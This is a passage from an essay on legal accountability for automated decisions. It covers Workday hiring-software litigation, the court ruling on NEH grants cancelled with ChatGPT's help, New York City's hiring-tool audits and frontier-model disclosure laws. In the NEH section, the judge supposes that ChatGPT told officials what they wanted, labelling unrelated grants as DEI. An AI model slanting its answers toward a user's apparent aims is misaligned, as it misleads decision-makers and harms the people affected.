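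The employers that use the software hold other records, but the applicants could not get those from Workday either. Workday's contract says that customers own their data (CDF Labor Law, 2026), so the judge found that Workday lacked the legal control that would have obliged it to produce the records. Some of the employers had meanwhile told the applicants to ask Workday, which makes the dispute an example of the "many hands" problem. The judge encouraged the parties to work something out.

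The applicants did win access to reports that Workday had prepared for federal agencies on the make-up of its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so the reports may show whether it knew of any disparities. In June 2026 another judge let claims under California's discrimination law proceed, partly because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools in the state, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

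### Grants cancelled with the help of ChatGPT

The fullest legal record of a decision made with a language model comes from *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds work in history, literature and similar subjects. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholars' organisations and individual grant holders sued, and Judge McMahon (2026) ruled that the cancellations were unlawful.

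Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office set up by President Trump, had led the review. They wanted to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff had already rated grants by their connection to DEI and related subjects. One of the officials, Justin Fox, then used ChatGPT to check grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted in each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked whether it related "at all" to DEI. He told it to answer yes or no, with an explanation, in under 120 characters.

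Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT's answer was yes for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Its explanation for the plastics history mentioned only plastics, waste and local officials, and ended with the tag "#DEI".

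McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is possible but untested. The wording of the question alone could explain many of the answers, since almost any humanities project relates to culture or identity in some way. Someone could test this by giving the same version of the model the same descriptions with a neutral question. ChatGPT's own short explanations would not settle the matter, since they may not reflect how it reached its answers.

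### Who made the decision

The government maintained that the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, whose name was on the letters, had made the decision. The judge found from emails and sworn testimony that he had only let DOGE use his name. DOGE staff wrote the letters, typed his signature and sent them from an address outside the agency. McDonald had objected to cancelling projects whose listed explanation showed no link to DEI, but wrote in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

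McDonald, whose signature appeared under the decisions, also testified that he had not known about ChatGPT and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to cancel. He could not explain or defend the decisions, and when lawyers showed him some of ChatGPT's explanations, he agreed that they made no sense.

McMahon lists the facts that she says drive her legal analysis. One is that DOGE staff controlled the choice of grants, using keyword searches, ChatGPT's explanations and other criteria. Lawyers could establish this without examining ChatGPT's weights, by using the question Fox had typed, the spreadsheet of answers, the emails and witness testimony under oath.

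The letter reproduced in the opinion informed grant holders that their grants no longer matched the agency's priorities and that they had failed to comply with the terms. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. In court, the government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, but none showed how anyone had selected the grants. After the judge ordered another search, it produced about 3,700 more, which revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. Loomis knew that a tool had scored him, but a grant holder who accepted the letter, or a judge who accepted the first 27 documents, would not have known that a tool was involved.

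McMahon held that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She ordered the NEH to reinstate the grants, according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants Terminated* (2026). The plaintiffs got a much better result than Loomis or CK did, but the case took thirteen months and required organisations that could afford to sue.

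### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of some hiring software without waiting for a complaint, whereas lawsuits uncover problems after the harm. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

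The audit is simple. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the group selected most often. If the tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The calculation needs only outputs and group membership, so even the most opaque network is no harder to audit than a formula with two weights. But the ratio does not show whether the rejected applicants were qualified or why the tool rejected them. It also does not show whether the tool treats disabled or older applicants differently, because the law covers only sex, race and ethnicity. An employer that publishes a poor ratio may keep using the tool under this law, although the ratio may become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit.

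Few employers have published anything. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators had searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, under a narrow definition, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt or is ignoring the law.

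The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. New York's state comptroller reviewed it in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, and had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible cases. They also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and three quarters of the calls never reached the right department. Enforcement that relied on complaints was likely to struggle, since candidates who receive no notice seldom know that software has assessed them.

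In a 2024 study, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the New York law. They concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it left key terms vague and auditors had trouble getting data. As in the Workday case, the employer has the applicants' records and the supplier has the tool, and it may be that neither has recorded the applicants' race. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem is, but they help explain why a legal duty to audit produced so few audits.

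Such laws make at least some audit results public, though mandatory audits may be less thorough than the tests a company's lawyers would commission. Workday kept its bias tests private partly because it had not carried them out for a regulator. A company cannot claim the same protection for a summary that the law requires it to publish.

### Developers of the largest models

Laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have so far relied more on disclosure than on audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest of them to publish a safety framework that includes how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing its most serious risks, but they don't have to hire any. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits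 companies that sign it to independent evaluations of their riskiest models, with exceptions such as when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Unlike an auditor in New York, who calculates a fixed ratio, an evaluator of a frontier model has to decide what to look for. Readers therefore learn little from a report that outsiders took part unless it also states what access they had and for how long.
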